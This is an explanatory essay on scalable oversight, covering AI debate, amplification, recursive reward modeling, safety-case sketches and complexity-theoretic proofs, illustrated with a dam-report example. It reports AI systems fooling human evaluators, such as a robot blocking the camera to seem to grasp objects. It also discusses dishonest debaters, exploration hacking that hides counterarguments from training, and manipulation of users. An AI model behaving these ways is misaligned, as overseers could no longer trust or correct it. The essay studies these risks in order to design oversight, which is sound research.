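# Does more argument lead to truth? The premise behind debate, amplification and recursive reward modeling

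## Three ways to supervise AI systems that know more than their judges

Scalable oversight is the branch of AI safety research that studies how a weaker supervisor can evaluate a stronger AI system, usually with help from other AI systems. Three proposals from 2018 still shape the field. In debate, two AI systems argue before a judge and are rewarded for winning. In amplification, a person answers a hard question by splitting it into easier ones for AI assistants, and a model then learns to imitate the result. In recursive reward modeling, people use AI systems they have already trained to help them evaluate the next, more capable system. Researchers at OpenAI published the first two proposals, and a group at DeepMind published the third. Each relies on the premise that more argument, decomposition or critique makes a limited judge's verdict more likely to be true.

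### Rewarding an answer nobody can check

Developers train language models partly by reinforcement learning. The model produces an output, some procedure assigns it a numerical reward, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. A program can calculate the reward in a game of Go, but for most useful work the reward has to come from human opinion. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people score or compare outputs, a separate reward model learns to predict their judgments, and those predictions serve as the reward.

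A system trained on human feedback can learn to fool its evaluators. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* described an early case in 2017. A robot that was supposed to grasp objects learned to put its manipulator between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to grasp it. The researchers fixed this by adding thick white lines to the picture as a visual cue for the evaluators.

Suppose engineers write a three-hundred-page report on an old dam and conclude that it can safely stand for another thirty years. A supervisor asks an AI system whether the conclusion is correct, and the system answers yes, with two fluent pages of reasons. She can follow an argument, but she cannot redo the structural analysis, and she has only one afternoon. If she rewards answers that seem sound to her, training will produce more of them, whether or not they are correct. *Debate Helps Supervise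 Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi et al., 2023) makes this point about RLHF: if evaluators cannot tell true outputs from false ones, it will train models to sound truthful without necessarily being truthful.

Suppose also that the conclusion is wrong because the engineers took the strength of the foundation concrete from test cylinders cast when the dam was built, and the concrete has weakened since. The supervisor would see the problem in a minute if she were shown the right table and the note beneath it. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, use a similar case, a legal contract of several thousand pages in which a second AI system only has to point a human to a few flawed lines. They aim for human feedback as good as the person would give if she understood all the reasons behind the system's output and had unlimited time to reflect.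 The three proposals are different ways of showing the supervisor the right table.

### Debate

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, describe a game with five steps.

1. Both systems receive the question.
2. Each states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The systems take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the exchange and decides which system won.
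5. One side's gain is the other's loss, so each system learns whatever raises its own chance of winning.

The judge is the person or weaker model that decides who wins the debate. Irving and colleagues suggest an instruction as simple as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing."

In the dam case, one debater defends the engineers' conclusion and the other challenges it. The challenger first objects that the strength figure for the foundation concrete comes from the original test cylinders. The defender replies that the engineers cut that figure by a fifth to allow for aging, and shows the page. The challenger answers that the cut applies only to the upper wall, and shows the table for the foundations, which uses the original figure. If the defender has no reply, the judge can decide after reading perhaps three pages out of three hundred.

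A debate stays short because it follows a single line of dispute. A full case for or against the dam would be a tree of points, replies and replies to replies, too large for anyone to read in an afternoon. The debaters trace one path through it, each choosing the branch that most damages the other side. A debater that drops its line and starts a new one loses, because the game treats the abandoned point as the best one it had. The challenger would lose, for example, if it switched from the concrete to drainage. Irving and colleagues admit that this rule would be unnatural in a human discussion, where people learn from each other as they go, but they have in mind debaters at the end of training, which already make their strongest arguments.

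When a debate concerns a large document, no one has to read all of it, because the debaters can reveal small pieces in their statements. Those pieces have to be genuine. If a debater could forge a table, the judge would have no firm evidence on which to base a verdict. Because human time is also scarce, Irving and colleagues propose training a model to predict human verdicts and letting it judge most of the debates.

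Researchers label debaters by position, calling the one that defends the true answer the honest debater and its opponent the dishonest debater. In the original proposal, each system picks its own answer, so both may argue for the truth. Experimenters usually assign the sides because they want to see whether the honest debater wins.

### Amplification

In amplification the judge, rather than an opposing debater, decides which part of the report to look at. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) starts from a human expert H and a model X that is still in training. Amplify<sup>H</sup>(X) denotes H working with several copies of X on one problem. H receives a question Q and poses a subquestion Q₁, which a copy of X answers with A₁. She uses that answer to choose the next subquestion, and after a fixed number k of subquestions she writes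 her own answer A to Q.

For the dam, she might ask which calculations the thirty-year figure depends on, then where the inputs to the foundation calculation come from, then how much concrete of that age usually weakens. She never has to see the whole report. Christiano and colleagues discuss a very similar case, a question about the largest risks of a design described in a hundred-page document. They suggest that a person could split the question while looking only at small parts of the text. Each subquestion then depends on a smaller part, until the remaining questions are about isolated facts.

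X then learns to predict the composite's answer directly from the question. Because the person's time is again the bottleneck, a second model, H′, learns from the recorded transcripts to imitate how she chooses subquestions and combines the replies. Most of the training data then comes from H′ working with copies of X, and the person supplies new transcripts as X changes.

At first X answers at random, so the composite can answer only what the person, H, could have answered alone. X learns those easy answers. H can then answer slightly harder questions by breaking them into easy ones for X, and X learns those answers too. The cycle repeats, with X always learning from a composite slightly better than itself. In principle, the growth is exponential. If every question splits into five and the process climbs four levels, one answer at the top represents 5⁴, or 625, simple answers at the bottom.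 Christiano and colleagues hope the end product will approximate an exponentially large team of copies of H.

The finished model answers in one go, without the team, and may reach its answer in a way that looks nothing like the person's decomposition. The process never uses an outside standard of correctness, because what counts as a good answer is implicit in how she splits questions and combines the replies.

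*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) uses the term "imitative amplification" for the version in which the model copies the composite's answers. In that paper's version, the composite also inspects the model as it changes. Christiano and colleagues expect that many real applications would instead derive a reward from the composite and train the model to maximize it, which brings amplification close to recursive reward modeling.

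### Recursive reward modeling

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) builds on the reward model from RLHF. A user gives feedback on outcomes, a reward model learns what she wants from that feedback, and an agent learns by reinforcement how to deliver it. The user has to evaluate the results but doesn't need to know how to produce them. This fails when she cannot evaluate the results, so Leike and colleagues repeat the process in stages. The user first trains an agent, A₁, on a task narrow enough for her to evaluate unaided. At each later stage k, agent A<sub>k−1</sub> helps her evaluate agent A<sub>k</sub> as she trains it.

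In recursive reward modeling, the dam report fits most naturally as the output of the agent the supervisor is training. She first trains A₁ to trace any number in a document to its source, which she can check by looking. With A₁'s help, she trains A₂ to test whether a calculation follows from its inputs and whether the inputs suit the purpose. When A₃ produces a three-hundred-page report, she scores it using A₂'s findings, including one about the test cylinders. Leike and colleagues give a similar example, in which one agent runs experiments and writes a research paper while another reviews whether the experiments were done properly and whether the text reflects the results.

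Someone has to divide the evaluation into parts that together cover everything. If no assistant checks drainage, A₃ can write anything about drainage without lowering its reward. Leike and colleagues suggest having one agent propose the division and another criticize it for omissions. With each added stage, the user does a smaller share of the checking and relies more on the agents below.

"Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling" classes recursive reward modeling as an instance of amplification, with reward modeling in place of imitation. In amplification, the human and her helpers write an answer for the model to copy, whereas in recursive reward modeling they score an answer written by the system being trained. That answer may be one they could never have written themselves.

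### From a verdict to a reward

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, gives a recent and fully specified example of how a judge's verdict becomes a numerical reward. (RLAIF is the variant of RLHF in which an AI judge replaces the human evaluators.) One model acts as both generator and critic, under different prompts. The generator writes a solution to a competition-style mathematics problem, and the critic reads it and writes a critique, with a penalty for exceeding a word limit. Each role also has private reasoning that neither the judge nor the other role sees. The judge, a smaller model whose weights stay fixed during training, reads the problem, the solution and the critique and votes on whether the final answer is correct.

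The judge votes eight times and the average becomes the reward. If six votes favor the generator, it receives 0.75 and the critic receives 0.25. Both rewards then update the one model that plays both roles. The problems have known answers, but Kenton and colleagues use those answers only to measure how accuracy changes, not in debate training. Apart from penalties for length and format, the model learns only from the votes. In the dam example, a "yes" that won six of the eight votes would earn 0.75 even if it were false, and a model can learn to win such votes.

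Kenton and colleagues also train the generator alone, with the judge reading only its solution, to find out what the critic contributes. Most studies of debate need a comparison like this, and the usual one is consultancy, in which an AI system (or, in some studies, a human expert) argues for one answer with no opponent. Michael and colleagues introduced consultancy. Their judge sees two possible answers, one of them correct, and questions an expert whom the experimenters assign to the correct answer half the time. The expert gets twice the space per turn that a debater gets, so the judge reads the same amount of argument per round in either condition. They designed consultancy as a worst case of RLHF, in which the expert's dishonesty is certain in half the sessions instead of only possible.

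A consultant assigned to defend a false answer half the time is an easy baseline to beat, and some of debate's advantage over it may come from that assignment. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) therefore uses open consultancy, in which the system argues for the answer it produced itself. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) includes another variant, double consultancy, which gives the judge a case for each answer. Neither side sees what the other wrote, so any further gain from debate must come from refutation. A reported win for debate over "consultancy" can mean quite different things depending on which version the researchers used.

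### Arguments for a decision and arguments for training

The supervisor might read a debate to make an immediate decision, such as whether to let the reservoir fill, or to produce a reward that trains the debaters. Irving and colleagues proposed debate for training. They write that once training is over, the system can stop after step 2, where it states its answer, and skip the debate. Someone who later asks about a dam would then get only an answer, and the arguments meant to make it trustworthy would have taken place during training, about other questions. The teams in amplification and the assistants in recursive reward modeling also serve to produce a training signal.

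Most of the experiments, though, test whether argument helps a judge decide a question, not what happens when models are trained on the judge's verdicts. Michael and colleagues measured how often human judges picked the right answer with human and AI debaters, but did not train any model on the verdicts. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (October 2026) records which of two statements a judge believes, and how confidently, before the judge sees any argument, and records the verdict afterwards. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), the researchers only prompted existing models to play the roles, and they call their results a proxy for how debate would fare in training. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) goes further by generating several arguments and selecting among them for persuasiveness,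 which imitates some of the pressure of training without changing the model.

Decision-time results still matter because ordinary use of AI already looks like consultancy, as *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) observes. A person deciding whether to accept one model's answer hears only one side and can only ask the model questions. That person needs the verdict to be accurate, while the goal of training is a model that gives accurate answers after many thousands of verdicts. Either can happen without the other. A judge who errs at random one time in five still favors true answers on average, so training can succeed with her. A judge who errs rarely but predictably, for example by trusting any table with enough decimal places, can judge fixed debaters well but do badly against a model that has had time to learn this weakness.

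Some work falls between the two uses. Elasky and colleagues don't train any models, but they evaluate the judge's verdicts as reward labels, measuring how often the judge correctly grades a stronger model's code or puzzle solutions. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) outline how a company might argue that an AI research agent is safe to use internally. Under their plan, the agent keeps training on judged debates while it works, to keep its error rate from rising as its tasks change. They limit the plan to settings where a few wrong answers do little damage, because training on a verdict can correct the agent's later answers but not the one it has already given.

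## Where each proposal assumes that argument favors truth

In the debate proposal, Irving and colleagues state the premise as an explicit claim that in the debate game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." They add that whether this holds in a given setting is an empirical question. If it does, they hope that both debaters will tell the truth as convincingly as they can at every Nash equilibrium of the game (every pair of strategies where neither side can do better by changing only its own). They also hope, on the same condition, that ordinary training can find something close to such an equilibrium, and that the resulting systems will be about as capable as systems trained without safety measures.

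The word "harder" covers several conditions. For the challenger in the dam debate to beat a false "yes", a refutation has to exist, the challenger has to find it, and the supervisor has to accept it despite the defender's replies. Irving and colleagues worry most about the supervisor. People tend to judge an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion, which is called belief bias, so a false opening statement that fits the supervisor's beliefs might survive a sound reply. The researchers also imagine a dispute over a proof thousands of pages long, in mathematics the supervisor has never seen. The debaters narrow it to a single inference, whose form she may be able to check without knowing what its terms mean. Irving and colleagues leave open whether real people can do this reliably, and whether a debater could slip in a step that merely looks logical.

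The judge's opinion also has to settle by the end of a debate. Irving and colleagues concede that the method isn't working if each new statement still swings the judge to the other side at that point. Experimenters can at least measure this by asking for the judge's opinion after different statements.

### Splitting questions and grading answers

Christiano and colleagues name their "key assumption" too: a person can coordinate several copies of the model so that together they do better than one copy alone. The improvement can be small, since answers from ten copies are worth learning from even if they are only 10 percent better than one copy's. Their example is designing a transit system, where separate copies estimate the costs or judge how well the system serves different groups, and a person weighs the results. As evidence that this will work on real problems, they note that human organizations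 often outperform individuals, and that copies of a model would not have the office politics that organizations do.

The analogy between amplification and an engineering firm is weaker than it looks. A firm may let one person spend months on the foundations of a dam, while amplification is meant to split a question into pieces that depend only on isolated facts. Christiano and colleagues used a hand-written program to do the splitting in their experiments, so, as they acknowledge, the results don't show whether people can split interesting real-world tasks.

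The idealized limit of amplification is called HCH, for "humans consulting HCH". A person answers a question with the help of assistants, each of whom is the same person with the same kind of help, and so on without end. Some researchers treat HCH as the gold standard for amplification and judge a trained system by how closely its answers match HCH's. But the definition doesn't ensure that HCH's answers are true, because a mistake that the person always makes will turn up at every level.

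Even rare mistakes matter in a tree that size. Suppose each of the 625 simple answers at the bottom of a four-level tree has an independent 1 percent chance of being wrong. If all of them have to be right, the top answer is right about once in 500 times. The person therefore has to catch errors as she combines the answers. In Christiano and colleagues' experiments, the program standing in for her returned a question mark when the answers to its subquestions contradicted one another.

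In recursive reward modeling, the premise is the second of two numbered assumptions. The first is that a system can learn what users intend accurately enough. The second is that, for many tasks, "evaluation of outcomes is easier than producing the correct behavior." Leike and colleagues support it with an analogy from complexity theory. With known algorithms, finding a round trip through a network that visits every point exactly once can take exponential time, but anyone can quickly check a proposed trip. The trouble with the analogy is that a trip can be checked just by following it through the network, while a report on a dam can't be checked just by reading it, because its worst error may be in a table that looks ordinary.

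Leike and colleagues also make an exception for yes-or-no questions, where evaluating an answer can be as hard as producing it. The supervisor's question about the dam is one of these. They propose asking for an explanation as well, because an explanation is typically easier to evaluate than to produce. But this remedy relies on the same premise, and it helps only if she can tell a sound explanation from a fluent defense of the wrong answer.

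The recursion works only if evaluation stays easier at every level, so each assistant needs a simpler and narrower task than the agent it helps to evaluate. Leike and colleagues give the example of an agent that writes a fantasy novel, with assistants that summarize the plot or check the grammar. They leave open whether one assistant's small mistakes become larger mistakes in the next agent. If developers could bound that growth, trust in each level would justify trust in the next, as in a proof by induction.

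### Five conditions

The premise supports an oversight proposal only if five conditions hold:

- Existence: for a true answer there is an argument whose every step the judge could check.
- Findability: the honest side can produce that argument, or find the flaw in a false one, at a cost comparable to its opponent's.
- Recognition: the judge prefers the best honest case to the best dishonest one.
- Length: adding rounds, steps or levels raises accuracy and does not lower it.
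- Training: models trained on the judge's verdicts learn to give true answers and not merely to win.

The three assumptions can fail separately. Existence fails if, for example, an engineer correctly judges a foundation unsound from forty years of experience but could never lay out her reasoning step by step. Findability fails if the decisive note is one of ten thousand and the challenger misses it. Recognition fails if the challenger shows the supervisor the note but she doesn't see why it matters.

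| Condition | Debate | Amplification | Recursive reward modeling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Existence | Needed; raised as a worry | Needed; stated | Needed; stated as a demand that the checks cover everything |
| Findability | Needed of the debaters; part of the central claim | Needed of the person who splits the question; stated | Needed of the assistants; stated only as a demand for simpler tasks |
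| Recognition | Needed; stated as an open question | Needed when she combines answers; stated by Irving and colleagues | Needed; part of the second assumption |
| Length | Needed; stated, with a way to measure it | Needed; stated as a demand that teamwork help at all | Needed; stated as an open question |
| Training | Needed; stated as a hope | Milder while the model imitates, full once it earns a reward; left to future work | Needed; stated as possibly the method's greatest weakness |

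Debate and amplification differ most in whether a person must be able to find the right way to break a question down. AI safety researcher Rohin Shah drew this distinction in a discussion under Abram Demski's essay *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*. Factored cognition is the idea that people can solve hard problems by breaking them into small, separate pieces. In the strong version, a person can either answer any question correctly herself or split it into subquestions and combine the answers correctly. In the weak version, every correct answer has a tree of subquestions that she can verify step by step, but she might never have found the tree herself. Amplification needs the strong version, while debate needs only the weak one and debaters capable enough to find the tree.

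Demski thought even the weak version was clearly false as worded, because there is a fact about what Plato had for lunch two days before he met Socrates and no argument will ever establish it. Shah replied that the honest answer in such a case is that nobody can know. Existence is therefore a claim about answers that someone could justify, and a debate has to reward admitting ignorance when it is warranted. Irving and colleagues also ask for this, but they want the debater to justify its claim of ignorance, since otherwise "nobody can know" would win every debate.

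### Demski's defeaters

Demski wanted a case for debate that did not depend on factored cognition. He starts from the hypothesis that whenever an outcome violates a person's values, someone could explain to her why it is bad. He calls such an explanation a defeater. A supervisor with a trustworthy source of defeaters could choose among proposals fairly safely, because the source would give a reason against any proposal that was bad enough. Training an AI system to object to proposals isn't enough to provide such a source, since the system may learn to produce clever objections to good and bad proposals alike. Demski therefore assumes that bad defeaters have defeaters of their own, and so on at every level.

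The support for this is conceptual. If nobody could ever explain to us what was wrong with an outcome, it is hard to see how it would violate *our* values, and Demski thinks much the same about arguments. This is somewhat persuasive, but Demski himself says the hypothesis about outcomes "isn't clearly true or false". Armstrong (2019) doubts that hypothesis in *Can there be an indescribable hellworld?* He points out that only finitely many things can be described to a person, and fewer still without changing her values in the process. He sees no reason why all the worlds beyond that limit should be good.

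Under Demski's rules, the judge scores each turn as it comes. A debater gains 1 point for an apparently decisive defeater and loses 2 when the opponent defeats its argument. Conceding loses no further points. Suppose a beaten debater lies instead of conceding, and the opponent refutes the lie with probability *q*. Ignoring later turns, the lie gains 1 − 2*q* points on average, so lying scores better than conceding only if *q* is below one half. If the penalty were 1 point, the lie would gain 1 − *q* on average, so lying would score better whenever there was any chance that the opponent wouldn't refute it.

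By the same arithmetic, an honest debater can do better to concede and let a lie stand. Exposing the lie gains 1 point but risks losing 2 to a false rejoinder that fools the judge, so conceding is better when the chance of such a rejoinder is above one half. An average advantage for honesty is therefore not enough, because some lies are much easier to tell than others and a debater can choose the easy ones.

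Shah raised the worst case, in which every argument, honest or not, has some reply that convinces the judge. No scoring rule based on the judge's decisions could then make honesty the only equilibrium, because nothing in the game would distinguish honest arguments from dishonest ones. Demski came to agree that anyone who talks of an honest equilibrium must assume that misleading counterarguments don't exist, since it isn't enough for them to be hard to find. He fell back on the argument that debaters that had become honest in training might stay honest, because an honest debater would have to "invent the whole art of lying" in a single training step. He thought it would be hard to gain confidence in the assumptions behind this argument, and he wrote that spelling it all out had somewhat lowered his faith in debate.

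Other readers of the essay found other gaps. Even if a flaw has a simple description, Demski's assumption does not guarantee that the judge will see that the description fits the argument. One commenter imagined a student with a popular-science grasp of quantum mechanics who spends a week with two superintelligent tutors, one trying to raise her test score and the other trying to lower it, without knowing which is which. The commenter expected her to do badly.

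Another reader asked what happens if each reply has to be twice as long as the last. If the first speech takes ten minutes, the eighth takes more than twenty-one hours, and each reply explains convincingly why the speech before it only seemed right. Every argument in this exchange has a defeater, as Demski assumes, but the exchange doesn't help the judge.

### Honesty as a winning move

Critics object that plans for overseeing AI through debate, such as the one by Shah and colleagues, assume a debater whose goal is to reach the truth. Defenders reply that the debaters' goal is to win, and that researchers have proved honesty is a winning strategy in several versions of the game. Those proofs rest on modeling assumptions, such as that the debaters are capable enough, but they do not require that anyone can give a debater the goal of being truthful.

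This is a good answer to that objection, but it also shows how little the theorems guarantee about any real system. Many of them show that honesty is one winning strategy, so dishonest strategies may do equally well, and defenders accept that reinforcement learning may settle on something other than the equilibrium.

The judge, however, must try to find the truth. That is reasonable to expect of a human supervisor, but most plans use a model instead for most debates. One suggestion is to have each generation of AI, once aligned, judge the next. Critics respond that no existing model is aligned well enough to be the first judge.

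### The premise as a safety case

Engineers in fields such as defense write safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a particular way. The sketch by Buhl and colleagues puts debate into this form, and doing so forces the premise into the open. It makes four main claims:

1. Training has brought the agent close to an equilibrium of the debate game.
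2. Near such an equilibrium, the agent is wrong in at most a small fraction ε′ of cases.
3. While the agent is in use, continued training keeps its error rate below a slightly larger figure, ε.
4. An agent with that error rate cannot cause unacceptable harm in the setting where the company uses it.

The second claim contains most of the premise that argument favors truth. Nobody can check the agent's answers directly, so Buhl and colleagues compare debate with an imaginary process, M, in which a judge rules on every path through the full tree of arguments. M would take far too many rulings to run in practice. The company would have to show that debate gives nearly the same answers as M, and that M's answers are mostly true.

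The sketch lists ways both halves can fail. M may be unable to reach some truths because people know them only from long experience. Buhl and colleagues think this is especially likely in AI research, where a scientist may be unable to defend her taste in projects by deduction. A false conclusion may also get through if a term changes meaning between branches. In the dam report, "strength" could mean strength at casting in one subclaim and strength today in another, and a judge who sees one branch at a time would find nothing wrong with either.

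Debate may also fail to match M because of obfuscated arguments, which are long false arguments whose flaw neither debater can find. Buhl and colleagues hope that a newer form of debate avoids these, but it also assumes what they call stability, meaning that small changes in the probabilities fed into the process do not change its overall answer. They do not yet know how to support that assumption and leave its evidence box empty.

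On recognition, they worry only about judges' systematic errors, because training should average out random ones. They expect good human input to be among the hardest parts of the case to secure.

The claim about training raises a danger that Irving and colleagues do not list. In exploration hacking, a model avoids trying certain strategies so that training never reinforces them. A debater might, for instance, never use a certain kind of counterargument, to keep people from learning about it. The case needs evidence that the model has not done this, and Buhl and colleagues say that nobody yet knows how to get that evidence robustly. They conclude that the overall argument "is not strong with current techniques."

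*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticizes safety cases of this kind for a different reason. In industries with a long history of safety cases, engineers use them throughout a system's life to find and reduce hazards, whereas alignment researchers tend to present them as justifications after development ends. The criticism is fair, but it concerns only how companies would use a safety case, and the gaps in the debate argument would remain in any format.

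### Would truthful answers be enough?

Some people argue that if all five conditions held and debate produced truthful systems, this would solve alignment as a whole, because anyone could ask a truthful system what the right thing to do is and then do it. In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Michael (2024), lead author on the consultancy experiments, calls this a motte and bailey, in which people defend a modest claim and then use it as if they had established a bolder one. The modest claim is that oversight will lead to whatever conclusion a sufficiently dedicated and thoughtful person would reach. It does not follow that the system will do what its user wants, because nobody has a way to supervise that.

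One of the two gaps Michael describes is the specification gap, between what a user says and what she has in mind. An overseer who grades the system sees only the instruction. The supervisor might ask whether the dam can stand for thirty years, get a true and well-argued "yes", and never learn what she needed to know, which is that a cheap repair now would save a costly one later. She could grade the answers herself, but users value different things, so no single debater would know which arguments matter to all of them. Training also needs a model of the judge. Researchers could plausibly agree on standards of evidence for such a model, but they would struggle to build one that represents the wishes of every future user.

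The idealization gap is deeper because people are often wrong about what they want, and a system can manipulate them into wanting something else. Ideally a wiser version of the user would do the grading, but no such person exists. Michael proposes experiments in which an AI system helps a naive user work out what she wants and how to say it. The system would succeed if she later judged her new instructions to be better. He accepts that a system could also manipulate someone into that judgment.

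His objection does not undermine debate as a way to get true answers to factual questions. Buhl and colleagues mostly keep to such questions. They restrict their agent to conceptual and empirical questions about AI research, exclude those that depend on value judgments, and list the step from honesty to alignment among their open problems.

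## Proofs that a limited judge can settle a long argument

The strongest support for the premise comes from complexity theory, the branch of computer science that sorts problems by the resources a computer needs to solve them. Its results about debate use three classes of problem:

- P contains the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.
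- NP contains the yes-or-no problems where every "yes" has a proof that a computer can check in polynomial time, such as a proposed round trip through a network.
- PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with a polynomial-time algorithm and asked which problems it could settle with help. Without help, the judge can settle problems in P. If one system can offer a proof, the judge can settle problems in NP. If a second system can reply, the judge can settle whether the first has a statement that beats every possible reply, and each further round lets it settle questions that depend on one more reply. When the number of rounds can grow polynomially with the size of the question, debate can settle every problem in PSPACE.

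The 2018 theorem is that for any problem in PSPACE, one can choose a polynomial-time judge so that optimal play gives the right answer. Optimal play means that both debaters make their best move every time, however much calculation that takes. The designer can also fit the judge to the problem, which nobody can do with a person. Irving and colleagues present the result as an analogy.

### Halving a million-step dispute

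Suppose the thirty-year figure for the dam comes from a simulation that advances the dam's condition in 1,048,576 steps of about fifteen minutes each. The defender says the dam is still sound at the end, and the challenger says it isn't. The supervisor can calculate one step by hand, but not a million.

The defender states the dam's condition at the midpoint. If the challenger accepts it, they continue with the second half of the simulation, and if the challenger rejects it, they continue with the first half. The defender then states the condition at the midpoint of that half, and so on. If the defender's account first goes wrong at step 700,000, the debate runs like this:

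| Round | Steps in dispute | Defender states the condition after step | Challenger |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 to 1,048,576 | 524,288 | Accepts |
| 2 | 524,289 to 1,048,576 | 786,432 | Rejects |
| 3 | 524,289 to 786,432 | 655,360 | Accepts |
| 4 | 655,361 to 786,432 | 720,896 | Rejects |
| … | … | … | … |
| 20 | 699,999 and 700,000 | 699,999 | Accepts |

Since 2<sup>20</sup> is 1,048,576, twenty rounds leave a single step. The debaters agree on the dam's condition before step 700,000 but disagree on it afterwards, so the supervisor calculates that step and declares a winner.

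An honest challenger can always catch a defender whose ending is false. Correct steps from a correct start never lead to a false ending, so at least one half must contain a wrong step, and the challenger picks that half. If the defender is right, every midpoint it states is true, and a dishonest challenger can only lead the supervisor to a step that checks out. Irving and colleagues use the same halving to count the primes below a huge number. The debaters narrow the range until the judge only has to test whether one number is prime.

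Doubling the length of the simulation adds only one round, so a simulation of 2<sup>100</sup> steps would take a hundred rounds. But the honest debater has to know the true condition at every midpoint, and no computer could run 2<sup>100</sup> steps. The 2018 theorem avoids this problem by assuming that the debaters have unlimited computing power. If their computing power is limited, a false argument may contain an error that neither debater can find.

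The supervisor also has to get the last step right, because it is the only step she checks and a mistake there decides the whole debate. And this protocol works only for deterministic simulations, in which the same starting condition always leads to the same result.

### Questioning separate copies

Halving also requires the debaters to state each midpoint in full. If the dam's condition took billions of numbers to describe, the defender would have to summarize it, and could then interpret the summary differently depending on which half the challenger attacked.

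*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) credits Barnes and Christiano with a remedy called cross-examination. The challenger questions separate copies of the defender that can't communicate with each other. With a language model, this can be as simple as asking the same model again with the earlier debate removed from its context. A copy that doesn't know which half is under attack can't adjust its answer to protect that half. The defender must therefore either contradict itself or stick to one complete account, which the judge never has to read in full.

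Cross-examination extends debate from PSPACE to NEXP, the class of yes-or-no problems whose proofs may be exponentially long and take exponential time to check. It also makes the dam debate much shorter. The defender writes out all 1,048,576 steps, the challenger names step 700,000, and the supervisor checks that step.

Similar theorems exist for amplification and recursive reward modeling. In the proofs in *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* (2020), a person carries out one step of a long computation and passes the rest to the model, which, if optimally trained, continues the computation correctly. A follow-up, *Weak HCH accesses EXP*, shows that both methods can solve the problems in EXP, which are those a computer can solve in exponential time.

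Readers of the first essay disagreed about what such proofs are worth. One argued that if these problems lie outside P, no physical machine can play optimally, so the proofs don't establish that any system we could build is safe. Another replied that knowing what would happen at the optimum is still useful, and that people trust a learning algorithm more if it provably reaches the best policy given unlimited resources. The same reader warned against treating a person as a polynomial-time algorithm. Complexity classes describe how difficulty grows with size, so a problem in P can still take more time than a supervisor has. For example, multiplying a trillion numbers together is in P, but no person can do it.

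### Debaters with limited computing power

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras designed doubly-efficient debate to remove the assumption that debaters have unlimited computing power. Debater A claims that a computation of *T* steps gives a certain answer, and debater B disputes it. Some of the steps require human judgment. In the basic version, the honest debater needs to do at most a logarithmic factor more work than the computation itself, and it wins even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The judge needs only a fixed number of human judgments, however large *T* is.

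The proof treats human judgment as an oracle, a function that anyone can query but nobody can look inside. The debaters use what they learned in training to predict what a person would say, and only the judge's queries go to real people. In one of Brown-Cohen and colleagues' examples, a researcher wants to know whether caffeine helps college students learn. Her plan for reviewing the literature excludes studies with clear methodological flaws. Deciding whether a flaw is clear takes human judgment, so checking the whole review could take a person a very long time. Debater A carries out the plan and gives its reasons, debater B objects to one step, and human raters look only at that step.

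Raters disagree with each other, so A has to predict a probability. Suppose A says there is a three-quarters chance that a rater would call a certain study flawed. If B objects, the question goes to a group of raters, and A wins if the share who call it flawed is close enough to three quarters. If B doesn't object, the debaters settle the step by a random draw with the probability A stated. Each debater contributes a random number to the draw, so neither can rig it.

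Small errors in these probabilities can add up, so that an error of one in a million at each step of a million-step computation could change the final result substantially. The theorem therefore needs a stability condition, called a Lipschitz condition. If no answer from the oracle changes in probability by more than δ, the probability of the final answer must change by less than *K* × δ, for a fixed number *K*. With *K* = 2, a shift of one percentage point in the raters' opinions moves the result by less than two points. In the worst case, *K* is about as large as *T* and the method saves nothing.

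The fixed number of human judgments is still large, and it grows with *K*². With the constants in the published protocol, *K* = 1 requires 192 × 150² × ln 100 samples of human opinion on the disputed step, or about 20 million. *K* = 2 requires about 80 million. A tighter proof might lower these figures, but the current theorem shows only how the number of judgments grows, not that collecting them would be practical.

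Debater A must also be able to set out its reasoning in steps that a person could check. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, an essay on the same model, gives a partial defense of this assumption. Human judgment and whatever the AI system does are both computations. According to a widely held thesis about computers, either can simulate the other with only a polynomial slowdown, so a human-checkable version of the system's reasoning should exist. The essay concedes that this version may be far too long to write out. For example, if the number of steps is squared, a million steps become a trillion.

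Unlike the 2018 proposal, doubly-efficient debate continues after training. B keeps checking A's work without human feedback, and the user trusts A's output only if B finds no flaw.

### How much the judge has to read

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) calculates how little of a debate the judge needs to read. Its measure, debate query complexity, is the smallest number of bits (single yes-or-no values) that the judge must read to decide correctly. The paper represents the computation being debated as a circuit of simple logic gates. The defender writes down the output of every gate, and the challenger points to one that is wrong.

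For a circuit of 1,048,576 gates, the judge reads 23 bits: 20 to learn which gate the challenger means, one for that gate's output and two for its inputs. In general, the judge reads at most log₂(size) + 3 bits, where size is the number of gates. There is also a proof that for every problem debate can settle efficiently, the number of bits grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. The judge can't do much better. If the answer depends on every bit of a million-bit input, the judge has to read about 20 bits, and choosing which bits to read at random saves at most a few.

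Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2026) take this as strong theoretical support for debate as a practical method. I think "practical" goes too far, because the result measures how many bits the judge reads, not how hard they are to judge. Anyone can check an AND gate, but it takes some engineering knowledge to see why the strength of a fresh test cylinder is the wrong figure for an old foundation. The debaters in this model again have unlimited computing power, and the transcript can be enormous even though the judge reads almost none of it. The researchers leave open what happens with limited debaters, questions about human values, or a judge that is an opaque language model.

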